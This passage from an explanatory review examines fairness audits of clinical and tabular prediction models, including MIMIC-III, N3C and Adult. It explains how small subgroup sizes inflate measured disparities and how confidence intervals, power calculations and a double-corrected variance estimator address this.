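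Patients who declined to state their race did not have unusually high death rates at either hospital (12.6% in MIMIC-III and 0.9% at Stanford). A plausible explanation is that patients have to be well enough to decline, whereas "unknown" includes people who were too ill to answer. If so, the recorded groups are missing some of their sickest members. If Hispanic patients are as common among the unknowns as among patients with a recorded race (about 3.6%), counting them would add about 79 stays and 16 deaths to the Hispanic group and raise its death rate from 8.1% to 9.4%.

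Researchers usually classify people with no recorded race as "Other", and these people make up about three quarters of the benchmark's cases in that group. Results for "Other", the group with the highest error in Chen and colleagues' study, may therefore mostly reflect them.

Hospitals outside the United States may not record any patient's race or ethnicity. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-warning model for circulatory failure that uses intensive-care data from Bern. The patients are 65% male. The data do not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status, so the developers could not check whether the model works equally well across those groups.

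### Varying the inclusion rules for COVID-19 patients

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) tested how much inclusion rules matter by building many versions of one cohort from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a US database with records from more than 70 institutions and about 22 million patients. The task was to predict which adults hospitalized with COVID-19 would die in the hospital.

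They started with four choices, each with two reasonable options:

- whether to identify cases by laboratory tests or by diagnosis codes;
- whether to find hospital stays by a text search or by the database's own variable;
- whether a positive test could come up to seven or up to ten days before admission;
- whether to drop records without an exact admission time.

These choices gave 16 cohorts. Two more choices, whether to drop records without a provider identifier and whether to drop those without a location identifier, raised the number to 64. The researchers trained three kinds of model on each cohort and tested them on every cohort.

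They measured performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the lowest and highest AUC for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees.

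| Test patients | 16 cohorts | 64 cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.63–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Men | 0.65–0.75 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Women | 0.66–0.77 | 0.60–0.91 |
| White | 0.64–0.75 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Black | 0.63–0.75 | 0.61–0.90 |
| Asian | 0.65–0.82 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Hispanic | 0.67–0.78 | 0.62–0.93 |

The same method could look useless or almost perfect for Asian patients, depending on which records the researchers kept. The rule on admission times had the most influence in the set of 16. In the set of 64, the provider filter also mattered.

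It is unclear how much of this variation is noise, because Haghighathoseini and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals. They argue that the database is large enough to detect differences in AUC and that resampling was too demanding for their computing environment. But the size of the whole database does not make estimates for a small group within it more precise. Even if the inclusion rules had no effect, the gap between the lowest and highest of thousands of results would be wider for a small group than for a large one.

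Logistic regression, tested on the same cohorts, had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.81 for Asian patients and between 0.68 and 0.75 for White patients. If small test sets were the main cause of the wide range with gradient boosting, logistic regression should have varied about as much. It varied less, which suggests that gradient boosting, the more flexible model, learned something quite different from one cohort to the next.

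Some of the ranges are also hard to reconcile. Across the 64 cohorts, gradient boosting reached 0.90 for men and 0.91 for women but never more than 0.78 overall. That is barely possible when almost every patient is a man or a woman, so the overall and subgroup rows may not cover the same combinations of cohorts. Some models have an AUC of zero for Native Hawaiian and multiracial patients only because there were no cases. The study is good evidence that inclusion rules can change subgroup results, but the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

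### Auditing a mortality model

Röösli and colleagues audited a benchmark neural network that uses 17 measurements from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. Its accuracy on the MIMIC-III test set was 89.6%, barely better than the 88.4% it would have scored by predicting survival for everyone. The model identified only 25.5% of the deaths (95% interval 21.1% to 29.9%).

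They audited the model in three stages, testing it first on held-out MIMIC-III patients, then on all 6,407 Stanford stays, and finally on held-out Stanford patients after retraining it on Stanford data. At each stage they compared groups by sex, ethnicity and insurance, using the AUC and a second measure focused on how well the model identifies deaths.

Both measures are sensitive to the death rate, so Röösli and colleagues attributed a gap to the model only if the two groups had similar death rates or if the difference should have favoured the group that did worse. The gap between Black and White patients met this condition. In the MIMIC-III test set, 9.7% of Black and 11.3% of White patients died, which should have made prediction easier for Black patients, yet the model did worse on them by both measures. It also did worse on Black patients at Stanford, where 9.3% of Black and 8.7% of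 White patients died, and the gap grew after retraining.

The researchers used the bootstrap to estimate the noise. They drew 10,000 new test sets at random from the original test rows, with repeats allowed, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They call the difference between Black and White patients significant in all three stages.

The best evidence for a real gap is that the results of the first two stages agree, because the patients came from different hospitals on opposite coasts. The third stage adds little evidence because only 354 Stanford stays belonged to Black patients. If a fifth of these stays were in the test set, they would have included about 71 stays and about five deaths at the reported death rate of 7.3%. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the resampling ignored repeat stays by the same patient. In MIMIC-III, Black patients averaged 1.36 stays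 each and White patients 1.17.

A shortage of training rows does not fully explain the gap. Röösli and colleagues note that the model had no such problem with Asian or Hispanic patients, though both groups are much smaller than the Black group in MIMIC-III. The result for insurance is less consistent. Medicaid patients got worse predictions than privately insured patients in MIMIC-III and after retraining, but not when the original model was tested at Stanford.

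Other audits of MIMIC models have been more favourable. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* concludes that the mortality models it studied were fair. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), a readmission model met its fairness thresholds in all 16 subgroups. The gap between racial groups was 0.011 in AUC and 3.4 percentage points in the share of readmissions missed. These models and tasks differ from the benchmark's, so the results do not contradict Röösli and colleagues. According to the readmission paper, race is missing or inconsistently recorded for some patients, which could hide a gap or create one.

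### Performance within broad race categories

All these audits treat "Asian" or "Hispanic" patients as one group. Movva and colleagues had finer categories, because emergency patients in Boston could choose an entry such as "Asian - Chinese" instead of "Asian". Their dataset has about 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients, whom they sorted into 26 detailed groups within four broad ones. Some of the detailed groups consist of patients who gave only a broad category, and these groups account for 92% of visits by White patients but 39% of visits by Asian patients.

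Some of the detailed groups are small. Korean patients made 774 visits (500 patients), Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding scheme puts under White, made 1,466 (820 patients), and Cuban patients made 779 (250 patients). The researchers tested two existing clinical scores and trained three models, one for each outcome: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death or rapid transfer to intensive care (6%), and a return visit within 72 hours (3%). At the overall 3% rate, Korean patients would have had only about 23 return visits.

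The audit by Movva and colleagues did more than the others to separate real gaps from noise. They repeated the split into training and test data 1,000 times and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. Each range shows how much a result could vary from one split to another, and running more splits doesn't by itself narrow it. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

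The trained models still performed differently among detailed groups within broad groups. In 34 of 48 combinations of outcome, broad group and performance measure, at least one detailed group differed significantly from the broad group as a whole. Predictions of hospital admission were worse for Colombian, Mexican and South American patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. Brazilian patients had worse predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes. For several outcomes and measures, performance varied more among the five Asian groups than among the four broad race groups.

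The false positive rate differed significantly in all twelve combinations of outcome and broad group, but the AUC differed significantly in only six. A false positive rate depends on a fixed cut-off, so it can be higher simply because a group's patients are older or sicker. The AUC comes closer to measuring how well the model distinguishes between patients within a group.

For return visits, only one of the four measures differed significantly among Asian groups. There were about 23 positive cases among Korean patients, so the tests could miss even a large gap.

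### Sex differences in the liver and heart tables

Straw and Wu rebuilt four kinds of published model for the Indian liver data. They trained each on 70% of the rows, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times with new splits. On average, the models detected a larger share of the ill men than of the ill women. The gap in this share, the true positive rate, was 24 percentage points for logistic regression, 21 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), 19 for naive Bayes and 2.6 for a support vector machine. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this gap, because three of the four models were slightly more accurate on women.

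To check for noise, Straw and Wu ran a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, on the 100 pairs of results. The test assumes that the 100 experiments are independent, but every split reused the same 583 people. With enough repeats, almost any gap would become significant, however few women the table contained. Two of the p-values are also inconsistent with each other. For the support vector machine, the p-value is 0.04 for the gap in the true positive rate and 0.08 for the gap in the false negative rate, although the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

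With 92 ill women and 324 ill men, sampling error alone gives each gap a 95% margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points. The three large gaps are well outside that margin, so the models probably miss more disease in women in the population that the table represents. The gap of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance.

Across 100 splits of a heart failure dataset, Straw and colleagues' random forest missed 36.0% of the deaths among women and 28.5% among men. They report this 7.5-point difference as significant (p < 0.01), but the dataset has only 34 women and 62 men who died, which gives the difference a margin of error of about 20 points. A typical test set had about ten women who died, and the miss rate for women had a standard deviation of 16.7 points across the splits, more than twice the difference between women and men.

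Straw and colleagues found a larger gap of 11.7 points in a second table, on coronary artery disease. They call it the Cleveland dataset, but the Cleveland file has 303 patients and their training set alone has 522 rows, which implies a full table of about 746. They probably used a version that combines data from several hospitals.

They also searched for papers on machine learning for heart disease and read 60 in full. Only three mentioned sex differences in how well the models worked, and none looked at race or ethnicity.

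## How sampling error grows as a group shrinks

In Straw and colleagues' heart-failure experiment, the miss rate for women had a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points across the test sets. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 15 points for a rate of 36% on ten people, so the small number of women who died is enough to explain most of the variation.

### The standard error of an accuracy

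Score each test row 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The group's accuracy is then the average of n scores. If the model is right on a share p of the wider population that the group represents, a single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

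standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true accuracy p is unknown, so researchers use the measured accuracy in its place. The simple 95% confidence interval is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In large samples, an interval computed this way contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

Lum and colleagues drew a test set of about 14,650 rows from Adult. About 12,600 of the people in it (86%) were White, and about 130 (0.9%) were American Indian or Eskimo. Suppose a model is right for 90% of the smaller group and 87% of the larger one.

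- American Indian or Eskimo: √(0.90 × 0.10 / 130) = 2.6 points, for a margin of ±5.2 points.
- White: √(0.87 × 0.13 / 12,600) = 0.3 points, for a margin of ±0.6 points.

The smaller group's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The larger group has 97 times as many people, but its margin of error is only about nine times narrower. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many.

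The standard error of the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here the gap is 3 points with a margin of ±5.2, so the model could be 2 points worse on the smaller group or 8 points better. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 130 people in the smaller group, so adding any number of White test rows would leave the margin at ±5.2.

The formula assumes that the model is fixed and the rows are independent. Rows for members of one household in Adult, or for repeat stays by one patient in MIMIC, are not independent. If everyone in a group appeared twice, and the model were always right on both rows or wrong on both, 130 rows would carry only as much information as 65, and the true standard error would be 41% larger than the formula gives. The usual correction adds a term for each pair of related rows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer,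 Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests this correction on simulated language-model evaluations with several questions about the same text. With small samples, even the corrected confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely.

### Rates based on a few positive cases

For a true positive rate, n in the formula counts only the group's truly positive cases. In Adult's training set, 36 of the 311 American Indian or Eskimo people earned over $50,000, a base rate of 11.6%. At that rate, a test set with 30% of the group's 470 rows would have about 16 positive cases. If the model found 60% of them, the standard error would be √(0.60 × 0.40 / 16), or 12 points, and the simple interval would be about ±24 points. The false positive rate would be calculated from about 125 negative cases, so its estimate would be much more precise.

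With so few cases, the simple interval itself becomes unreliable. The table compares it with three alternatives for a model that finds 10 of 16 people, the closest possible result to 60%, and for two very good results.

| Positive cases found | Simple | Wilson | Jeffreys | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 39–86% | 39–82% | 38–83% | 35–85% |
| 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 82–106% | 72–99% | 74–99% | 70–100% |
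| 16 of 16 (100%) | 100–100% | 81–100% | 86–100% | 79–100% |

The methods give similar intervals when a model classifies 10 of 16 people correctly. At 15 of 16, the simple interval includes impossible accuracies above 100%. At 16 of 16, it has no width because the formula multiplies by the share of errors, which is zero, even though 16 correct predictions cannot prove that the model never makes a mistake.

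The Wilson interval avoids this by working from the possible true rates. It keeps each candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the result, using the standard error which that candidate implies. Take the perfect score. If the true rate were 85%, the standard error would be 8.9 points. The result would be 15 points away, or 1.7 standard errors, so 85% stays in the interval. If the true rate were 75%, the result would be 2.3 standard errors away, so 75% drops out. For x correct answers out of n and a measured rate r = x/n, the 95% limits are:

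(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96√n / (n + 3.84) × √(r(1 − r) + 0.96/n)

The centre of the interval is roughly the rate after adding two correct and two wrong answers, which pulls extreme results towards 50%.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian method that starts from a standard neutral distribution over the possible rates and updates it with the data. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" because it is often wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 cases. For more than 40, they prefer a simpler method that adds two correct and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the ordinary formula.

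The differences between the intervals matter when a model's true rate is high. If the true rate is 90%, the model will find all 16 positive cases about 19% of the time, and the simple interval will then run from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Over all possible results, the simple interval contains the true rate 81% of the time, the Wilson interval 93% and the exact interval 98%.

Adding a few cases does not reliably make the simple interval more reliable. Brown and colleagues calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 cases, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. The number of correct answers must be whole, so a small change in n can determine whether a fairly common result gives an interval that contains the true rate. Brown and colleagues also found that the textbook advice to use the simple interval once at least five or ten cases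 of each kind are expected gives no real protection against this problem.

Bowyer and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and generated 200 datasets for each one at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small samples. If a model gets every row right, every resample also has 100% accuracy, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, just as the simple interval does.

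### How many people a comparison needs

Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within three percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 384 test cases from the group (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). An accuracy of 60% requires about 1,024, because p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

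| Margin | Cases needed at 90% | Cases needed at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 92 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 369 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 1,024 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 9,220 |

Adult has 470 American Indian or Eskimo people in total, which is enough for the three-point margin only if nearly all of them are in the test set. The group is far too small to measure the true positive rate that precisely. Measuring a rate of 60% to within three points takes 1,024 positive cases, which at this group's base rate means about 8,850 test rows. With a 30% test split, the dataset would need about 29,500 people from the group, 63 times as many as it has.

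Suppose a researcher wants to detect a gap in a model's accuracy between two groups. Its accuracy is 90% for the large group, with negligible sampling error, and its true accuracy is 85% for the small group. The researcher will report a gap if the small group's 95% confidence interval excludes 90%. The chance of this is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%.

Suppose a group's true accuracy is 85% and the test should exclude 90% in 80% of samples. The measured accuracy must be at least 1.96 standard errors below 90% to exclude it, and the true accuracy must be another 0.84 standard errors lower for that to happen 80% of the time. The five-point gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 1.8 points. Solving √(0.85 × 0.15 / n) = 0.0178 gives about 400 people. Using the standard error implied by 90% in the test reduces this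 to about 316. If the comparison group is also small, its sampling error matters too, and two groups of equal size would need about 680 people each.

With only 130 people, the test would detect the five-point gap about one time in three. The true gap would have to be almost ten points for the test to have 80% power. A finding of "no significant difference" for a group of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well for that group.

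A researcher who publishes only the statistically significant gaps will also exaggerate their size. With 130 people, the simple interval excludes 90% only if the measured accuracy is about 83% or lower. So if the true gap is five points, any statistically significant estimate of it will be at least about seven points.

### What overall accuracy implies for a small group

When a group is too small to measure, it is tempting to rely on the model's overall accuracy, which is usually precise. But it puts almost no limit on how badly the model can do on a small group. Let A be the overall accuracy, s the group's share of the test rows, a its accuracy and b the accuracy on everyone else. Then:

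A = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Since b cannot exceed 100%, the lowest possible value of a is the one that goes with perfect accuracy on everyone else. Setting b to 1 and solving for a gives:

a ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / s

If the right-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The model that Lum and colleagues trained on Adult had an overall accuracy of 87.3% and so an error rate of 12.7%. It could therefore have misclassified every member of any one group that makes up less than 12.7% of the test set. The table applies the formula to several groups. The shares for women and Black people are from the whole file, and the others are from the test set.

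| Group | Share of rows | Lowest accuracy compatible with 87.3% overall |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 85% |
| Women | 33% | 62% |
| Everyone who is not White | 14% | 9% |
| Black | 9.6% | 0% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.9% | 0% |

The same result follows from counting errors. The model made about 1,860 errors on the test set, 14 times the number of American Indian or Eskimo people in it.

Overall accuracy would hardly change if a model were wrong about every member of a small group, though no one would expect so extreme a failure. If accuracy for the American Indian or Eskimo group fell from 90% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points, not much more than its margin of error of 0.5 points. Overall accuracy would have to be 99.8% to guarantee even 80% accuracy for a group with 0.9% of the rows.

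### Scores that jump and scores that do not exist

A small group's score can take only a few values, and these change whenever the group gains or loses a member. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* by counting the possible confusion matrices. A group of n people can be divided among the four cells in (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 ways, which gives 56 matrices for five people, 286 for ten and 176,851 for a hundred. When few matrices are possible, each has a noticeable share of the probability, and adding one person can redistribute that probability abruptly.

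Suppose a model's true accuracy for a group is 80%, and an auditor requires a measured accuracy of at least 80%. With 14 people, the model needs 12 correct answers, because 11 of 14 is 78.6%, and it will pass 45% of the time. With 15 people, it still needs 12, which is exactly 80%, so its chance of passing rises to 65% even though the model has not changed.

Averaged over repeated samples, measured accuracy equals true accuracy at every group size, so what Briscoe and colleagues call "sample-size-induced bias" is not bias in the usual statistical sense. The jumps affect how scores spread around that average, so they cause the most trouble when someone compares a small group's accuracy with a fixed threshold or with the accuracy of a group of another size.

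For such comparisons, Briscoe and colleagues propose the MATCH test, which measures how unusual a group's score would be if the model worked as well for it as for a reference group. In their example, the reference accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 people scores 80%. If the model were equally accurate for both groups, the smaller group would score 80% or lower about 90% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The test uses the correct group size, which deals with the jumps, but it treats the reference accuracy as known exactly. That is reasonable for a large reference group but risky for a small one, and they list this issue as future work. They also propose Cross-Prior Smoothing, which adjusts a small group's confusion matrix towards that of the other groups.

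Some scores are undefined because the formula divides by zero. A group without positive cases has no true positive rate, and one without negative cases has no false positive rate. Briscoe and colleagues counted how many possible matrices leave each measure undefined. For ten people:

- accuracy is always defined;
- the true positive rate is undefined in 11 of the 286 matrices;
- the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions and labels agree, is undefined in 40;
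- the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct, is undefined in 66 under its original formula and in only one under a common simplified version.

Two programs can give different F1 results for the same predictions. If a model finds none of a group's positive cases, the original F1 formula gives no score and the simplified one usually gives zero. One program could therefore leave the group out of an average over groups, while the other includes it as the group with the worst score.

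These counts show when a score can be missing, but they are a poor guide to how often it will be, because they give every matrix equal weight. Matrices without positive cases make up only 11 of the 286, or less than 4%, but they are common when the base rate is low. At the 11.6% base rate from Adult, ten randomly chosen people will include no high earners about 29% of the time. At a base rate of 5%, the figure is 60%. Counting matrices therefore understates the problem for most small groups in these datasets.

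### Simulated groups with equal error rates

A model's measured performance can differ widely between groups even when it is equally good for all of them. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, measured how large these gaps can be in learning analytics, which uses student data to predict outcomes such as dropping out. They cite a study with only 18 Hispanic students that judged a model "somewhat" better for them than for White students because its AUC was 0.81 rather than 0.80.

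One simulation study generated true labels for datasets of 1,000 or 10,000 people and, instead of training a model, made each prediction by flipping the true label with a fixed probability. This probability was the same for everyone, so the true gap in error rates between groups was always zero. The study then compared the error rate of a target group of 10 to 4,000 people with that of everyone else. It varied the base rates and the flipping probability, ran each combination 100 times and reported the range that contained the middle 90% of the gaps.

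With a target group of ten, a base rate of 30% and 10% of labels flipped, the gap in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 points. The range is this wide because such a group has only seven negative cases. If the model wrongly flags none of them, the group's false positive rate is about 10 points below everyone else's, and if it flags two, the rate is about 19 points above. A single person can change whether the model looks biased against the group or in its favour. For groups of 500, the range was only about five points wide.

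The gap in false negative rates (the share of positive cases missed) varied far more when positive cases were rare. For a group of ten people with a base rate of 5%, it ranged from −12 to +90 points. A single positive case produces roughly one of these two values, depending on whether the model finds or misses that person.

#### A finding that changed

In 2025, Choi and colleagues concluded that the base rate and the error rate had little effect on how much the gaps varied. But their comparison could hardly have shown an effect of the error rate, because they tested flipping probabilities of 10% and 90%, which give the same standard error (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A probability of 50% would have given a standard error two thirds larger. The base rate did have a visible effect in their results. For groups of ten, the range for the gap in false positive rates was 23 points wide at a base rate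 of 5% and 34 points wide at 40%, as expected, since a higher base rate leaves fewer negative cases.

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) revised the conclusion in a longer study, *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, which added simulations of the AUC and reported that both factors matter, though group size matters most. The table shows the middle 90% of gaps in AUC for a target group of ten in a dataset of 1,000, when both groups have the same base rate and the true gap is zero.

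| True AUC | Base rate | Range of gaps in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | −0.56 to +0.40 |
| 0.6 | 40% | −0.23 to +0.29 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −0.34 to +0.12 |

A group of ten with a 10% base rate has one positive case, so its AUC depends entirely on where that person ranks among the other nine. If the true AUC is 0.9, the group's measured AUC can be at most 0.1 too high but can be much too low, so chance is more likely to make the group's result look very bad than very good.

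#### Intervals and bootstrapping

Choi and colleagues advise researchers to use large enough groups where they can, and to report a confidence interval for every gap. For gaps in false positive or false negative rates, they recommend Newcombe's hybrid score method, which calculates a Wilson interval for each group and combines the two. For the AUC, which is not a simple proportion, they recommend a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew. In 2026 they added that intervals are better than p-values, because readers tend to take a non-significant p-value as proof of no gap.

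They demonstrated both methods on 3,630 university students (2,381 women and 1,249 men). A logistic regression predicted who would graduate, so a false positive was a dropout predicted to graduate. The false positive rate was 67.9% for women and 61.6% for men, a gap of 6.3 points with an interval from −2.8 to +15.3. Neither group is small, but the test set contained only 30% of the students, including about 210 dropouts of each sex. The result is compatible with no gap or a gap of 15 points, so it is not evidence that the model treats women and men equally.

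The gap in AUC was 0.032, with a bootstrap interval from −0.004 to +0.069. This interval is probably too narrow, because Choi and colleagues describe resampling all 3,630 students, including those they had trained the model on. Resampling only the roughly 1,089 test students would make the interval about 1.8 times as wide.

Their advice to use bootstrapping when a researcher cannot collect more data needs a stronger caution for the smallest groups. Resampling cannot add kinds of people who are missing from the original sample. If a group of ten people includes one positive case, about 35% of resamples will contain no positive case and have no AUC, and in the rest every positive case will be a copy of the same person. The bias-corrected bootstrap differs from the basic version, whose intervals Bowyer and colleagues found too narrow, but it resamples the same ten people. For a true or false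 positive rate, a Wilson interval is easier to calculate and more reliable. For the AUC of a group with one or two positive cases, publishing the number of cases is more informative than publishing an interval.

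## Why measured gaps between many small groups are too large

A small group's measured accuracy may be far off in any one sample, but over repeated samples it averages out to the true accuracy. Measured gaps between groups are still too large on average, because chance raises some groups' scores and lowers others', which tends to spread the scores apart. A model that is equally accurate for every group can therefore appear much more accurate for some small groups than for others. Lum and colleagues calculated the size of this effect and proposed a way to remove it.

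### Disparity summaries and noise

A model tested on 40 language groups has 40 accuracy scores, too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore condense them into a disparity summary, a single number that measures how much the scores differ. Lum and colleagues collected five such summaries from research papers and fairness software and added a sixth, the variance.

| Disparity summary | Calculation | Where they found it |
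|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | Highest score minus lowest | Fairlearn (Microsoft) |
| Largest ratio | Highest score divided by lowest | Fairlearn, one paper |
| Largest deviation | Greatest distance of any group's score from the mean score | Two papers |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the mean score | One paper |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the mean score, divided by the number of groups minus one | Nowhere |
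| Generalized entropy index | A measure of economic inequality, applied to each score's ratio to the mean | AI Fairness 360 (IBM), LiFT (LinkedIn) |

None of these formulas accounts for group size. Suppose two groups have 50 people each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for both. Each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of 8 points. Over many test sets, the first score minus the second averages zero because positive and negative results cancel, but the absolute difference averages 6.4 points. If the true difference were 20 points and the noise stayed the same, the sign would almost never flip, and the average absolute difference would be only about 0.03 points too high.

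This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, those whose graphs never rise above a straight line drawn between two of their points. The absolute value and the square are both convex. The average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. If Yₖ is the measured score of group k and Ȳ is the mean score of all the groups, then over repeated test sets:

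average of |Yₖ − Ȳ| ≥ |average of (Yₖ − Ȳ)|

Each measured score averages out to the true one, so the right-hand side is the group's true distance from the mean. The measured mean absolute deviation is therefore too large on average. The maximum is also convex, so the highest measured score is on average at least as high as the highest true score. Similarly, the lowest measured score is on average no higher than the lowest true score, so the measured gap between the highest and lowest scores is on average at least as large as the true gap.

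Lum and colleagues could not derive a formula for the bias of every summary, so they also ran simulations. They split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups and varied how much the groups' true scores differed. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error increased with the number of groups.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) draws the same distinction between signed gaps, which are unbiased, and absolute gaps, which are too large, especially when the true gap is small relative to the noise. The paper is about comparing an updated model with a frozen one, where subtracting one absolute gap from the other does not necessarily cancel the bias. If noise inflates the frozen model's gap more, the update will seem to have reduced the disparity by more than it did.

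### The formula for the variance

The variance is the one summary for which Lum and colleagues found the exact bias. With K groups, the sum of squared distances from the mean equals the sum of the squared scores minus K times the squared mean. The expected square of a noisy score is the square of its true value plus its squared standard error. Noise therefore adds the sum of all the squared standard errors to the first term and one Kth of that sum to the second. Subtracting the two and dividing by K − 1 leaves exactly the average squared standard error:

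expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The derivation assumes that the errors of different groups are independent. That is reasonable for groups that do not overlap, but not for overlapping groups such as "women" and "Black women".

If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, the true variance between groups is zero. The squared standard error for each group is 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured variance between groups also averages 0.0032, a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution are about five standard deviations apart on average. By that approximation, the measured accuracies will span about 28 points, from roughly 66% to roughly 94%.

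The same total number of people would give a larger variance if the groups were unequal in size, because the smallest groups add more noise than the largest ones remove. In another simulation by Lum and colleagues, the 100 groups range from 10 to 90 people, and the average squared standard error is about 0.0044.

An attribute can also appear to have larger accuracy gaps than another simply because it divides the data into more groups. Lum and colleagues give the example of a text classifier tested on 15 age groups and 40 language groups. If 5,000 test cases were spread evenly across the groups and the true accuracy were 80% for every group, the largest measured gap would average about 8 points between age groups and 15 points between language groups. A developer would conclude that language was the bigger problem and might retrain the model to fix it, which could make the model less accurate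 for everyone.

### Why the bootstrap fails and what the double correction does

One remedy, based on the formula, is to estimate each group's squared standard error and subtract the average of these estimates from the measured variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers later used it in meta-analysis to measure how much effects differ between studies. The subtraction can produce a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero.

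A corrected estimate still needs a confidence interval. The obvious method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly resamples the people within each group and recalculates the variance.

This fails because the bootstrap adds a second round of noise to the first. Suppose a group with a true accuracy of 80% happened to score 66% in the original test. Its resampled scores will vary around 66%, so the original bad luck remains in every resample, and the resampling adds more luck of its own. For a group of n people with true accuracy p, the total variance of a resampled score is

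2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

In the example of 100 equal groups, this is about 0.0063, almost twice the original 0.0032. Subtracting one average squared standard error leaves about 0.003, so the interval suggests a real difference where none exists. The double-corrected estimator instead subtracts the whole expression, with the resampled accuracy in place of p.

Lum and colleagues tested all three versions 1,000 times in each of four simulated situations. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true variance.

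| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the first column were almost inevitable. A variance is zero only if all 100 scores are identical, which practically never happens in a resample, so an uncorrected interval almost always excludes zero, even when the groups are exactly equal. The double-corrected intervals are somewhat too wide when the groups are equal, but their coverage is close to 95% when the groups differ. Here the true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, a far larger spread than in most audits.

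These results apply to the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled values as the interval. Lum and colleagues left other versions to future work. At the time, neither Fairlearn nor LiFT reported any measure of uncertainty for its disparity summaries. Fairlearn has since added bootstrap intervals, and its users should check whether those intervals correct for the extra noise.

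### Race and age in Adult

Lum and colleagues applied the double correction to their income model for the Adult dataset. They calculated the variance of three measures (the share of people marked positive, the false positive rate and the true positive rate) across five races, eight age bands and the 40 combinations of the two. For the true positive rate, the double-corrected intervals for both race and age included zero, while the uncorrected intervals excluded it and so appeared to give strong evidence of a disparity.

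A 30% test set includes only about 16 high earners in the American Indian or Eskimo group, as calculated earlier, and about 11 in the "Other" group. Suppose the model's true rate of finding high earners were 60% for every race. The average squared standard error across the five races would be about 0.008, so the measured rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The two smallest groups would produce more than 90% of the variance.

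Even with the correction, the test could easily miss a 20-point gap between groups. By the same calculation, if the model really found only 40% of high earners in the American Indian or Eskimo group and 60% in every other group, the true variance would also be 0.008, no larger than the noise. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity does not show that a system is fair.

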